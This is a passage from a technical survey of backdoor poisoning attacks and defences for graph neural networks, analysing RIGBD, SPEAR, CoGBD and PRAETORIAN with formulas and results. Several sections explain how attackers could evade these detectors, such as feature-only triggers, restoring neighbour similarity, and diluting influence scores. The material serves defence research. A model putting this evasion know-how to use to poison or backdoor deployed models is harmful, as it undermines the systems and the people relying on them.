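where $p_i(c)$ is the probability that the model gives class $c$ on the full graph and $p_i^k(c)$ the probability in run $k$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart.

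If a two-class model gives a victim the target label with 95% probability when the trigger is attached and 5% when it is not, every run that removes the trigger adds 2.65 to the score. Ten runs at $\beta = 0.5$ then give a total of about 13. A clean node whose leading class slips from 95% to 90% adds only 0.017 per run. In tests with UGBA on Cora and ten runs, victims averaged 12.7, close to this estimate, and clean nodes with one to three edges averaged between 0.5 and 0.7. The gap was smaller on heterophilic graphs, where edges mostly join unlike nodes. On Texas, for example, victims averaged 4.1 and clean nodes with two edges averaged 1.5.

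How many runs does the defender need? If a single edge joins the trigger to the victim, the edge survives one run with probability $1-\beta$ and all $K$ runs with probability $(1-\beta)^K$. The chance that at least one run removes it is

$$1 - (1-\beta)^K$$

| Dropping rate | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 19% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| $\beta = 0.3$ | 51% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
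| $\beta = 0.5$ | 75% | 97% | 99.9% | >99.9% |

The formula agrees well with experiment when $\beta$ and the number of runs are small. With $\beta = 0.1$ and two runs, RIGBD detected about 17.4% of DPGBA's victims on OGB-arxiv, against a predicted 19%. At the default settings, the trigger's edge is practically certain to be dropped at least once, yet RIGBD found only 90.5% of the victims, so more runs would probably not find the rest. Some victims may be nodes that the model would place in the target class, or close to it, even without a trigger.

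An attacker who knows about RIGBD could use more edges. To disconnect a trigger with $m$ edges completely, a single run has to remove all of them, and the chance that at least one of $K$ runs does so is $1-(1-\beta^m)^K$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and 20 runs, this is 99.7% for two edges, 93% for three, 47% for five and 2% for ten. These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's advantage, because losing some of the edges also weakens a trigger, and the defender can raise $\beta$. The closest Zhang and colleagues came to testing an adaptive attack was DPGBA with two edges, and RIGBD still brought the ASR close to zero.

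### Why clean predictions should stay stable

In an ordinary GCN, thinning the graph would disturb clean nodes too, because a node's own features gain weight as its neighbours disappear. A node with four neighbours, all with the same number of edges as itself, supplies a fifth of its own sum in each layer. If it and its neighbours all lose half their edges, its share rises to a third. RIGBD's detection model therefore leaves out the self-loops:

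$$H^{(t+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(t)}\,\Theta^{(t)}\right)$$

If a run removes all of a node's edges, RIGBD puts them back for that run. The final classifier can be any GNN, with or without self-loops.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with this layer, random dropping leaves a clean node's expected representation unchanged. A neighbour's message survives with probability $1-\beta$. The degrees $d_i$ and $d_j$ of the two nodes also shrink by a factor of $1-\beta$ on average, which gives each surviving message more weight, and the two effects cancel:

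$$(1-\beta)\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)d_i}\,\sqrt{(1-\beta)d_j}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}$$

The proof treats the degrees as if they always shrank by exactly this factor, and it covers only a single layer before the nonlinear function. Nothing in the proof is specific to clean nodes, so the same cancellation applies to a trigger's message, and the theorem cannot explain why victims stand out. They stand out because each run either contains the trigger or does not, and the classifier's output changes a lot depending on which.

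A further theorem bounds how far a clean node strays from its expected representation in a single run:

$$P\big(\|h_i^k - \mathbb{E}[h_i]\|_2 \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2M\exp\left(-\frac{d_i^k\,t^2}{2\rho^2B^2M}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $d_i^k$ the number of neighbours that node $i$ keeps in run $k$, $B$ the largest feature value and $\rho$ the most by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector. The bound tightens as nodes keep more neighbours, but it is too loose for these graphs. If $t$ is set to $\rho B\sqrt{M}$, the greatest length that the representation can have, the bound becomes $2Me^{-d_i^k/2}$. On OGB-arxiv, with 128 features, this is below 1 only if a node keeps at least 12 neighbours. The average node there has about 14 neighbours and keeps seven. For most nodes, the theorem therefore does not rule out even a very large deviation, and the evidence for RIGBD comes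 from its measurements.

### Choosing suspects and unlearning the trigger

RIGBD ranks the labelled nodes by $s(i)$ and takes the label of the top node as the target label. It then moves down the ranking until it reaches two nodes in a row with other labels, and treats everything above them as poisoned. The number of nodes it flags therefore depends on the ranking, whereas Prune and OD remove a fixed share of the graph. On a clean graph, the highest-scoring nodes belong to various classes, so the list ends almost at once, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points in tests on six graphs.

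The rule relies on the attack having a single target label. If an attacker planted triggers for several labels, victims with different labels would alternate near the top of the list, and the list could end after only a few of them. Zhang and colleagues tested only attacks with one target.

The defender then trains a new model by minimising

$$\sum_{i \in S} \log f_{y_t}(G_i) \;+\; \sum_{i \in L\setminus S} \ell\big(f(G_i),\, y_i\big)$$

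where $L$ is the set of all labelled nodes, $S$ the set of suspects and $f_{y_t}$ the probability of the target label. The second sum is ordinary training. The first pushes down the probability of the target label on nodes that still have their triggers attached, so the model learns to treat the trigger as evidence against that label.

Deleting the suspected victims would be simpler but works less well. DPGBA's triggers resemble neighbours of target-class nodes, so they have some effect even on a model trained without them. On Cora, such a GCN still assigned the target label to 34.7% of triggered test nodes, compared with 14.3% for random guessing among seven classes. Deletion also leaves any victims that the defender missed in the training data. When RIGBD had found only 17.4% of the victims on OGB-arxiv, deleting them left an ASR of about 80%, while training against the target label on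 the same nodes reduced it to 1.86%. The undetected triggers are apparently similar enough to the detected ones that this training works against both.

Against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on six graphs, RIGBD kept the ASR at or below 0.34%, compared with 75% to 100% for an undefended GCN, and clean accuracy was about the same or slightly better. Such a low ASR makes sense for a model that has learned to avoid the target label whenever a trigger is present, because this also suppresses the ordinary mistakes that kept the ASR near 20% under Prune on Cora. Other groups have found RIGBD less effective against the same attacks.

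### SPEAR: a trigger without edges

Zhang and colleagues chose not to consider attacks that alter a node's own features, arguing that an attacker can more easily open fake accounts and link them to a person than edit that person's profile. This holds when the attacker targets someone else's account, but a fraudster who wants their own account to pass as legitimate can edit its profile freely.

Attacks that add edges also have a common weakness. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAR*, ran four of them on OGB-arxiv and found that each failed against at least one existing defence. DPGBA, for example, kept an ASR of 92% under OD but fell to 0% under RIGBD. SPEAR leaves all edges alone and rewrites a few entries of the victim's feature vector:

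$$x_i' = x_i + T(h_i), \qquad \#\{k : x_i'[k] \ne x_i[k]\} \le \Delta$$

$T$ is a learned trigger generator, $h_i$ summarises the features around node $i$, and $\Delta$ limits how many features may change. The attacker can also avoid changing sensitive features that a regulator might check, such as a customer's credit record.

The attacker prepares the attack in three steps:

1. Choose the victims. The attacker trains a GNN on the clean graph and, within each predicted class, picks the unlabelled nodes about which it is least certain, measured by the entropy $-\sum_c p_i(c)\log p_i(c)$. When a node's own features point clearly to its true class, they compete with the trigger and make it harder to learn.

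2. Choose the features. Every victim's trigger occupies the same entries, since the model would struggle to learn a pattern that moved around. The attacker ranks features by their average contribution to accurate predictions:

$$\phi(m) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{m\}} \binom{|D|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(r(S\cup\{m\}) - r(S)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of all features and $r(S)$ measures how well the GNN predicts the known labels using only the features in $S$. The formula adds feature $m$ to every subset and averages the improvement. OGB-arxiv's 128 features would require $2^{127}$ subsets, so an attacker has to estimate the value.

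3. Train the generator. As in UGBA, the attacker trains it against a surrogate model that learns from the poisoned graph. A further term in the loss keeps the altered features close to the originals. The generator receives $h_i$ rather than just $x_i$, so the trigger can allow for the neighbours' influence.

Random edge dropping does not reveal a trigger hidden in a node's own features. In a normal GCN, the trigger reaches the prediction through the node's self-loop, which RIGBD never deletes. RIGBD's detection model has no self-loops, but the node still passes its features to its neighbours in the first layer, and they pass part of them back in the second. Every genuine neighbour returns a share, so the backdoor does not depend on any single edge. When Pan and colleagues removed edges around SPEAR's victim nodes, the predictions changed no more than those of clean nodes.

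They also measured SPEAR's ASR under each defence. The attack could change five features or 2% of them, whichever was more, so about 29 on Cora, 10 on PubMed and Flickr, and 5 on OGB-arxiv.

| Defence | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 92.8% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Prune | 99.6% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| OD | 99.4% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 72.6% |
| RIGBD | 62.3% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
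| CoGBD | 0.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

RIGBD has no real effect on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, and little effect on PubMed. Its clean accuracy stays normal, so a defender would see no sign of the failure.

Prune may help the attacker. SPEAR makes a victim node unlike its neighbours, so Prune tends to remove the edges between them. The victim's own features, including the trigger, then make up more of the sum of messages it receives, or all of it if no neighbours are left. This would explain why Prune raised the ASR on three of the four graphs, though only by two or three points.

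### Comparing each node with its neighbourhood

Two papers from 2026 propose defences that do not depend on where the trigger is. *A2GBD* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first selects highly suspicious nodes, then has a "defence agent" choose and carry out a response to them. It does not need to know in advance whether the attacker changes edges or features. The paper reports consistently lower attack success rates and high clean accuracy on several benchmark graphs.

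CoGBD appeared a month later. Pan and colleagues base it on feature-based homophily, the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours:

$$\mathcal{H}(v) = \mathrm{sim}\big(x_v,\ \mathrm{AGGR}\{x_u : u \in N(v)\}\big)$$

A subgraph trigger changes the victim node's neighbourhood, and SPEAR changes the node's own features, so either attack should make the node less similar to its neighbours. The averages below are cosine similarities, and the clean values are nearly the same under all four attacks.

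| Nodes | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.81–0.83 |
| GTA's victims | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| UGBA's victims | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| DPGBA's victims | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| SPEAR's victims | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

CoGBD does not simply apply a threshold to this quantity. Like OD, it trains an autoencoder on the poisoned graph and looks for nodes with large errors, but its loss has three parts:

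$$\|X - \hat X\|^2 \;+\; \alpha_1\|M - \hat M\|^2 \;+\; \alpha_2\|X - \hat M\|^2$$

The matrix $M = AX$ contains the combined features of each node's neighbours. A two-layer GCN encodes each node, then one decoder reconstructs the node's features as $\hat X$ and another its neighbourhood as $\hat M$. The loss has three parts. The first is large for nodes with unusual features, and the second for nodes with unusual neighbourhoods. The third compares each node with its reconstructed neighbourhood, so it responds to low homophily. CoGBD's autoencoder does not reconstruct every possible edge, as OD's does, so its computation grows with the number of edges rather than the square of the number of nodes.

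Leaving out one part at a time on OGB-arxiv had very different effects on the ASR of the four attacks:

| Part left out | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Node features | 0.0% | 55.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Neighbourhood | 0.1% | 42.7% | 78.5% | 0.7% |
| Node against neighbourhood | 23.0% | 54.2% | 79.3% | 0.0% |

Any two of the defence's three parts suffice against SPEAR on this graph, where SPEAR's victims are extremely unlike their neighbours. The defence needs all three only against UGBA.

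The defender flags the nodes with the largest errors, 3% of the graph by default. It treats flagged nodes without a label as suspected trigger nodes and removes their edges. It treats flagged nodes with a label as suspected victims and trains the model against those labels, much as in RIGBD.

Like OD's quota, this one doesn't match the reported results. On Cora it covers only about 70 nodes, but CoGBD reportedly detected 74% of DPGBA's 40 victims and 64% of its 120 trigger nodes, or about 107 nodes in all. The Cora experiments must have used a larger quota or counted differently.

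### The weights and a misplaced sign

Many flagged nodes are innocent. OGB-arxiv's quota is about 4,100 nodes, while the attacker's 565 victims and their trigger nodes number at most 2,260, so the defender also flags at least 1,800 clean nodes. CoGBD therefore weights each node's part in training by a suspicion score, which the paper prints as

$$s_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(-\frac{e_i - \mu}{\tau\,\delta}\right)$$

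where $e_i$ is the node's reconstruction error, $\mu$ and $\delta$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the errors, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the score changes. The training loss is

$$\sum_{i \in L} (1-s_i)^a\,\ell\big(f(G_i), y_i\big) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i \in S} s_i^{\,b}\,\ell\big(f(G_i), y_i\big)$$

with fixed exponents $a$ and $b$. According to the text, a larger $s_i$ indicates a stronger deviation from normal. Suspicious nodes should then count less in the ordinary first sum and more in the second, which trains the model against their labels.

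The minus sign in the score reverses the weighting the paper describes. For a node whose error is two standard deviations above the mean, with $\tau = 0.5$ and both exponents equal to 1, the printed formula gives $s_i = 0.018$, so the node keeps 98% of its normal weight and contributes almost nothing to the unlearning. Without the minus sign, $s_i$ is 0.982 and the weights behave as described. This suggests a misprint, but the paper's introduction calls the unlearning weights "inversely related" to the errors, which fits the printed version. The paper also describes small values of $\tau$ as making the scores less discriminating, but dividing by a smaller $\tau$ makes them sharper. Anyone implementing CoGBD from the paper alone would have to guess which version produced the results.

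The weights mainly protected clean accuracy. Without them, accuracy on OGB-arxiv was 1.8 to 4.6 points lower, while the ASR stayed below 5% for all four attacks. With the full method, the ASR was between 0% and 7.3% for SPEAR and between 0% and 2.9% for the three subgraph attacks, and clean accuracy was at most one point below that of an undefended GCN. With 1,017 victims on OGB-arxiv instead of 565, SPEAR's ASR under CoGBD rose to only 3.9%, although the share of victims detected fell to 77%.

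CoGBD can keep the ASR low without finding the victims. When the quota was only 1%, it found none of UGBA's victims on OGB-arxiv but all of its trigger nodes. The ASR was still 0%, because a model trained without the triggers cannot learn to associate them with the target label. SPEAR has no trigger nodes to disconnect, so stopping it depends on finding enough victims. How reliably CoGBD does this is less certain than the low ASRs suggest, because the paper reports detecting 91% of UGBA's 565 victims on OGB-arxiv in one table and 66% in another.

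### What an attacker could do about homophily

Pan and colleagues state a theorem that, under any effective backdoor attack, the victims' expected homophily is lower than that of clean nodes. A lower average does not guarantee that a detector can tell individual nodes apart, and some of the differences are small. On OGB-arxiv, the average homophily is 0.800 for UGBA's trigger nodes and 0.835 for clean nodes. On Flickr, it is 0.310 for SPEAR's victims and 0.320 for clean nodes.

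CoGBD nevertheless found all of these nodes, so homophily can hardly be the whole reason for its success. The squared errors in its loss also depend on the length of a feature vector, which cosine similarity ignores. UGBA's triggers have unusually long feature vectors, and OD catches them as well.

The theorem's assumptions also carry much of the conclusion. For a feature attack, the proof splits the change to a victim's features into two components, $\Delta x = c\,g + r$. The direction $g$ moves the prediction towards the target label, and $r$ is at right angles to it. With the inner product as the similarity measure and $m$ as the neighbours' average features, homophily becomes

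$$\langle x, m\rangle + c\,\langle g, m\rangle + \langle r, m\rangle$$

The proof assumes that the middle term is negative on average, which is plausible, since a victim's neighbours mostly resemble its true class. It also assumes that the last term is not positive, on the grounds that a rational attacker has "no incentive" to raise it. But an attacker who knows that the defender measures homophily does have an incentive to raise it. For subgraph triggers, the proof simply assumes that the attack lowers the similarity by some margin.

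An attacker can restore the inner product more easily than the cosine similarity. Suppose the victim's features are $(1, 0)$, the neighbours' average is $(1, -0.3)$ and the target direction is $(0, 1)$. Adding $(0, 1)$ to the victim lowers the inner product from 1 to 0.7. If the attacker also adds 0.3 to the first feature, the inner product returns to 1 and the push towards the target is unchanged. Cosine similarity falls from 0.96 to 0.47 and then recovers only to 0.58, because it is divided by the length of the victim's vector, which both additions increase. Raising it further would require a weaker trigger or a still longer vector, and CoGBD's squared errors might detect the longer vector.

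An attacker could automate this. SPEAR's generator already takes a summary of the neighbourhood as input, but its penalty compares the altered node only with the original version of that node. Adding a penalty for low similarity to the neighbours would be a small change. The attacker could also train a copy of CoGBD's autoencoder and penalise its reconstruction error directly. Pan and colleagues tried neither approach, testing GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and SPEAR, which all predate CoGBD. Of these, UGBA comes closest to attacking homophily, but its similarity penalty covers only the trigger's own edges.

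## Scoring how strongly a node influences its neighbours

An attacker can disguise a trigger's features and may be able to restore a victim's similarity to its neighbours, but the trigger must still influence the victim to work. PRAETORIAN, a defence published by Yang and colleagues in May 2026, therefore looks for that influence. The attacker needs either many trigger nodes or a few strong ones, as in the earlier example where clean neighbours each add +1 and trigger nodes each subtract $x$. PRAETORIAN has a score for each case. It cut the average ASR of four standard attacks to 0.55%.

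### Two scores for every node

The internal-correlation score is for triggers made of several nodes. Such nodes tend to form a distinctive pattern that recurs at every victim, so the rest of the pattern gives away any missing part. To measure this, the defender trains a masked autoencoder on the poisoned graph. Each training round replaces the features of 10% of the nodes with a placeholder, and the autoencoder has to reconstruct them from the surrounding nodes. If $x_i'$ is the reconstruction of node $i$, the score is the inverse of the loss:

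$$S_{\text{int}}(i) = \frac{1}{\big(1-\cos(x_i, x_i')\big)^{\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = 3$$

The exponent exaggerates differences. A node scores 1,000 if its reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the original, but only 8 if the similarity is 0.5.

The external-influence score is for strong individual nodes. The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the poisoned graph, masks one node's features, runs the classifier again and measures how far the predictions for that node's neighbours have moved:

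$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} \Big(\mathrm{KL}\big(p_j, \bar p_j\big) + \mathrm{JS}\big(p_j, \bar p_j\big)\Big)$$

Here $p_j$ is the prediction for neighbour $j$ before masking and $\bar p_j$ is the prediction afterwards. KL is the divergence that RIGBD uses, and JS (Jensen–Shannon) is a related symmetric measure that never exceeds 0.69. If masking a trigger node lowers its victim's predicted probability of the target label from 95% to 5% in a two-class model, KL contributes 2.65 and JS 0.49. RIGBD would give the victim a high score, whereas PRAETORIAN gives the high score to the trigger node.

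Dividing by the number of neighbours prevents a node from scoring highly merely because it has many neighbours. It could also let an attacker evade the score by connecting a trigger node to nodes that it barely affects. A trigger node attached to one victim and nine such nodes would score 0.31 instead of 3.14. The extra edges would weaken the trigger somewhat, since a GCN scales down messages from well-connected nodes. Yang and colleagues do not report testing this evasion.

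PRAETORIAN adds the two scores after weighting each one. The weight is the number of suspected victims that the score finds on its own, multiplied by the number of suspected trigger nodes it finds. This is an odd measure of reliability, because a score that flagged many innocent nodes would gain weight. On PubMed, this weighting still worked better than equal weights against three of the four attacks. Against DPGBA, the ASR was 2.2% instead of 9.6%.

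All this masking takes time. Scoring the nodes took 43 seconds on Cora and 26 minutes on OGB-arxiv.

### From scores to suspects

Trigger nodes usually have no labels, but their victims do, and PRAETORIAN needs labels to work out the target. It therefore passes the scores along the edges. It raises each node's combined score to at least the third power, which makes high scores stand out, and then repeats

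$$s^{(p+1)} = D'^{-1/2}A'D'^{-1/2}\,s^{(p)}, \qquad A' = A - A_{\text{train}} + I$$

once for each layer of the model. $A_{\text{train}}$ contains the edges between labelled nodes, and $D'$ the degrees in $A'$. Without those edges, a victim can receive a high score from its trigger but cannot pass it directly to other labelled nodes.

If the graph contains a backdoor, the labelled nodes should now fall into a large group with low scores and a small group with high ones. PRAETORIAN first runs a statistical test for two peaks in the score distribution, and if it finds only one, it leaves the model unchanged. Otherwise it sorts the scores and puts the cutoff in the middle of the widest gap within the top 10%. If the top 10% were 9.1, 8.9, 8.8, 8.6, 8.5, 2.1 and 1.9, the cutoff would be 5.3.

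At least five of the nodes above the cutoff must share a label, or PRAETORIAN dismisses them as noise. If exactly one label qualifies, it becomes the suspected target label. PRAETORIAN then goes down the ranking and collects nodes with this label as suspected victims, stopping when it meets three nodes in a row with other labels. (Elsewhere the paper gives two as the default, but any value from one to five produced similar results.) Finally, it searches around the suspected victims and marks as trigger nodes those that score at least as high as the lowest-scoring victim.

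When Yang and colleagues replaced the gap rule with a fixed quota on PubMed, the ASR rose from about 1% to 66% with a quota of 1%, and to 35% with a quota of 15%. The 1% quota covered 97% of the victims, but only 19% of the nodes it identified as victims were correct.

The minimum of five may be a weakness, since an attack with only four victims would go undetected. The smallest attacks in the paper have ten victims, so it is unclear how well a backdoor with four would work.

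### Why removing the triggers is not enough

PRAETORIAN trains the final classifier by minimising

$$\sum_{i \in L\setminus S} \ell\big(f(G_i^{-}),\, y_i\big) \;-\; \sum_{i \in S\cup T} \ell\big(f(G_i),\, y_t\big)$$

where $L$ is the set of labelled nodes, $S$ the suspected victims, $T$ the suspected trigger nodes and $G_i^-$ the neighbourhood of node $i$ without any suspects. The first sum is ordinary training on the cleaned graph. The second trains the model against the target label on the original graph, as RIGBD does, but on trigger nodes as well as victims.

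Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 85% over four attacks and four graphs. The average was still 66% when Yang and colleagues removed all the nodes they had detected and retrained the model normally. Training the model against the target label on the victim nodes alone lowered the ASR further, and including the trigger nodes brought it close to zero.

A defence can detect nearly every poisoned node and still fail, because triggers can work on a model that has hardly seen them. One reason is that the victims it misses may be enough for the attack. On OGB-arxiv, PRAETORIAN missed between 50 and 80 of the 565 victims of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, and GTA sometimes succeeds with only 80. Another reason is that triggers can affect a model that was never trained on them, as DPGBA's did to some extent in RIGBD's tests.

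### Results on the standard attacks

PRAETORIAN kept ASR at or below 3.7% in all 16 combinations of attack and graph, with the highest value for UGBA on PubMed. It found 95% of victims and 91% of trigger nodes on average, and more than 98% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned. Clean accuracy averaged 68.8%, which is 0.62 points below that of models trained on unpoisoned graphs and slightly above that of undefended ones. The one large loss was under GTA on Cora, where accuracy was 76.9% with the defence, compared with 83.6% on the clean graph. The defence removed the backdoor there but repaired little of the damage the attack had done to ordinary predictions.

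Either score alone would have left large gaps, as these ASRs show:

| Attack | Score used | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | Internal only | 11.8% | 10.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SBA | External only | 5.2% | 10.2% | 0.1% | 48.6% |
| GTA | Internal only | 20.7% | 1.7% | 60.0% | 96.0% |
| GTA | External only | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UGBA | Internal only | 1.9% | 54.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
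| UGBA | External only | 3.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 99.1% |
| DPGBA | Internal only | 0.2% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| DPGBA | External only | 19.1% | 88.1% | 31.7% | 92.7% |

Yang and colleagues explain the pattern by the shape of the triggers. They write that on PubMed and OGB-arxiv, GTA and UGBA in effect use a single trigger node, and once it is masked, nothing is left to reconstruct it from. DPGBA's trigger nodes are densely connected, so the others keep the backdoor working when one is masked. This explanation fits the results for DPGBA everywhere, GTA on OGB-arxiv and UGBA on PubMed, but not for UGBA on OGB-arxiv, where internal correlation stopped the attack and external influence identified no victims.

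GTA on PubMed shows how much the unlearning contributes. Internal correlation found only 15.5% of the victims, yet the ASR fell to 1.7%.

### When a low reconstruction error is suspicious

OD and CoGBD treat nodes as suspicious when an autoencoder reconstructs them badly, whereas PRAETORIAN does so when its autoencoder reconstructs them well. Both approaches have detected the same attacks, which is possible because the autoencoders perform different tasks.

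OD's autoencoder receives a node's own features as input, so a large error means that the node is unusual for the graph. PRAETORIAN's autoencoder has to reconstruct features it isn't given, so a small error means that they can be predicted from the surrounding nodes. A trigger node can be both unusual for the graph and easy to predict from the other nodes of its trigger. The 565 victims have three trigger nodes each, which gives the autoencoder 1,695 examples from which to learn the pattern.

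The choice of error measure also matters. If a trigger node has the features (10, 10, 0) and the autoencoder outputs (1, 1, 0), the two vectors point in the same direction, so PRAETORIAN's loss is zero. The squared error, which CoGBD uses, is 162. UGBA's feature vectors have large magnitudes, so they can produce a large squared error even when PRAETORIAN's loss is small.

CoGBD's results are harder to reconcile with PRAETORIAN's, because both methods compare a node with its neighbourhood. The results probably differ because a node can be predictable from its neighbours without being similar to them. DPGBA's trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv are very unlike their neighbours, but an autoencoder can learn that nodes of one kind always occur next to nodes of another. With 565 victims on this graph, CoGBD found 69% of DPGBA's trigger nodes and PRAETORIAN found 87%.

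The two signals complement each other because they can stop different attacks. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on OGB-arxiv, OD alone reduced GTA's ASR to 0% but left DPGBA's at 94%, while internal correlation alone reduced DPGBA's ASR but left GTA's high.

Neither sign proves that a node is malicious. Genuine accounts with nearly identical profiles, such as the branches of one company, might also be easy to reconstruct from each other. Yang and colleagues warn that PRAETORIAN could flag hubs and members of minority groups, and that unlearning these nodes could make the model unfairly inaccurate for them.

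### Five attempts to get past the scores

The paper includes five tests with adaptive attackers. Only the white-box attacker trains triggers against the defence. The others modify existing attacks by hand in ways that should weaken one of the defence's steps.

**Single-node clean-label triggers.** The attacker uses one trigger node per victim, which leaves no pattern within the trigger, and picks victims that already belong to the target class. Masking the trigger node then changes little, because the victim's own features and its neighbours support the same label. The trigger generators keep the objectives of UGBA, DPGBA or both, and contain no term for PRAETORIAN's scores. These are the ASRs on Cora before and after the defence:

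| Attack | 10 victims | 40 victims | 160 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA | 92.2% → 6.8% | 93.7% → 0.4% | 93.1% → 0.3% |
| DPGBA | 53.7% → 18.1% | 67.0% → 0.4% | 81.2% → 0.0% |
| Both objectives | 21.6% → 13.9% | 31.7% → 6.9% | 49.0% → 0.6% |

DPGBA's 18.1% is the highest ASR in this test, and PRAETORIAN found only 28% of the victims in that case. The attacker does best with few victims because more victims make the pattern easier to detect.

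The last row also shows that a trigger can resemble both its victim and a typical node, but the attack is then less effective. With three trigger nodes and ten victims, the combined clean-label attack reached 68% against an undefended model, compared with 94% to 95% for either objective alone.

Yang and colleagues measured the 18.1% using adapted versions of UGBA and DPGBA, so it is not an upper limit. They knew of attacks designed for clean labels but found no public code for them. In March 2026, *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* introduced another such attack, BA-Logic, which optimises both the choice of victims and the triggers for this setting. The paper reports that BA-Logic outperforms existing attacks.

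**Random disruption** modifies SBA without any optimisation. The attacker adds random noise to the trigger features, with a standard deviation 30 times that of the original features. This destroys the correlation between trigger nodes. The attacker also connects each victim to all of its trigger nodes, so that the attack doesn't depend on any single one, and varies the number of victims and the size of the triggers.

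On Cora, an ASR above 80% required at least 80 victims or very large triggers, and clean accuracy fell by more than 10 points. Using 40-node triggers for 80 victims would also be conspicuous, because it would add 3,200 nodes to a graph of 2,708. But on PubMed, a larger graph, the attacker reached 80% with 640 victims or 50-node triggers, and clean accuracy fell by only about two points on average. The dilemma in the paper's title, between a weak attack and a noticeable loss of accuracy, is therefore much milder on PubMed. A defender might still notice the number of new edges, and OD would probably detect such noisy features.

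The reported results for smaller triggers conflict. The main text reports an attack success rate below 10% for triggers of up to 40 nodes, but the appendix reports only that it is below 50% for triggers of up to five nodes, except in attacks with 160 victims.

In a partial white-box attack on PRAETORIAN, the attacker replaces DPGBA's discriminator with a classifier that has the same architecture as PRAETORIAN's model and learns to recognise trigger nodes. PRAETORIAN reduced the ASR of this attack from 72% to 3%. In the full white-box attack, the attacker uses PRAETORIAN's model itself, and PRAETORIAN reduced the ASR from 98% to 0%.

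The full version still did a lot of harm. Clean accuracy was 72% before the defence and 68% after it, compared with about 84% on an unpoisoned graph, so an attacker who only wanted to make the model unreliable would have succeeded.

In the full version, two of the three trigger nodes initially went undetected. The third remained highly correlated with its surroundings, and its score spread along the edges and exposed the others. This suggests that the attack would be stronger if it penalised the most suspicious node of each trigger rather than all of them together. It is also unclear from the paper whether the attacker's loss included both scores and the cutoff, so an attacker with full knowledge may be able to mount a stronger attack than the one tested.

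**Asymmetric triggers.** The attacker poisons the training graph with weak triggers and uses strong ones at test time. During training, the attacker removes each trigger node with probability $p$ and multiplies the features of the remaining ones by $u^q$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The attacker can set $p$ and $q$ but does not optimise the triggers, which come from SBA and have five nodes each. Without a defence, the ASR averaged 85%. PRAETORIAN reduced it to 0% in every setting, even at $p = 0.9$, where it found and unlearned only 65% of the victims.

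An attacker can plant backdoors for several target labels at once, which might defeat RIGBD. PRAETORIAN treats each label that has at least five high-scoring nodes as a separate group. Against this attack, it reduced DPGBA's attack success rate from 90% to 0% and UGBA's from 96% to 2%. The minimum of five could matter more here than in an attack with one target label, since spreading ten victims over three labels could leave every group with fewer than five.

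### What the influence theorem proves

Yang and colleagues support their two scores with a theorem. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the change in the victim's class scores when the attacker adds only part $S$ of the trigger to a clean graph. They divide the effect of the whole trigger $T$ into "Harsanyi dividends", a concept from game theory. The dividend of a group is the part of its effect that its smaller subgroups do not account for:

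$$\Phi_S = \Delta(S) - \sum_{R\subsetneq S}\Phi_R, \qquad \Delta(T) = \underbrace{\sum_{t\in T}\Phi_{\{t\}}}_{EI} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{|S|\ge 2}\Phi_S}_{IC}$$

$EI$ stands for external influence and $IC$ for internal correlation. If $\Delta(T)$ has length at least $\Theta$, then at least one of $EI$ and $IC$ has length at least $\Theta/2$, because two vectors shorter than $\Theta/2$ cannot add up to one of length $\Theta$. The same holds for any division of an effect into two parts, so the theorem is little help in detecting a trigger. PRAETORIAN does not calculate $EI$ or $IC$, as this would require testing every subset of the trigger. The paper describes its two scores as practical substitutes for them.

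The substitutes can diverge widely from the theory. Suppose a trigger has two nodes, and either one alone shifts the victim's score by 1, as do both together. Then $EI = 2$ and $IC = -1$, so in theory the trigger has a strong external influence. But masking one node leaves the other to cause the full shift, so $S_{\text{ext}}$ is zero. Now suppose the score shifts by 1 only when both nodes are present. Then $EI$ is zero and $IC$ is 1, yet masking either node reverses the shift, so $S_{\text{ext}}$ is high. The mismatch arises because the dividends measure the effect of adding nodes to a clean graph, whereas $S_{\text{ext}}$ measures the effect of removing one node from a complete trigger.

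DPGBA appears to benefit from this kind of redundancy on OGB-arxiv, where it links the victim to all three trigger nodes. External influence alone found none of DPGBA's victims. Internal correlation made up for this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it always will.

The theorem also assumes that the trigger has a large effect on the victim. This must hold at test time, when the attacker wants to change a prediction, but the defender computes the scores on training victims. Under clean-label poisoning, the trigger need not change the predictions for those victims.

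### Triggers that add no nodes

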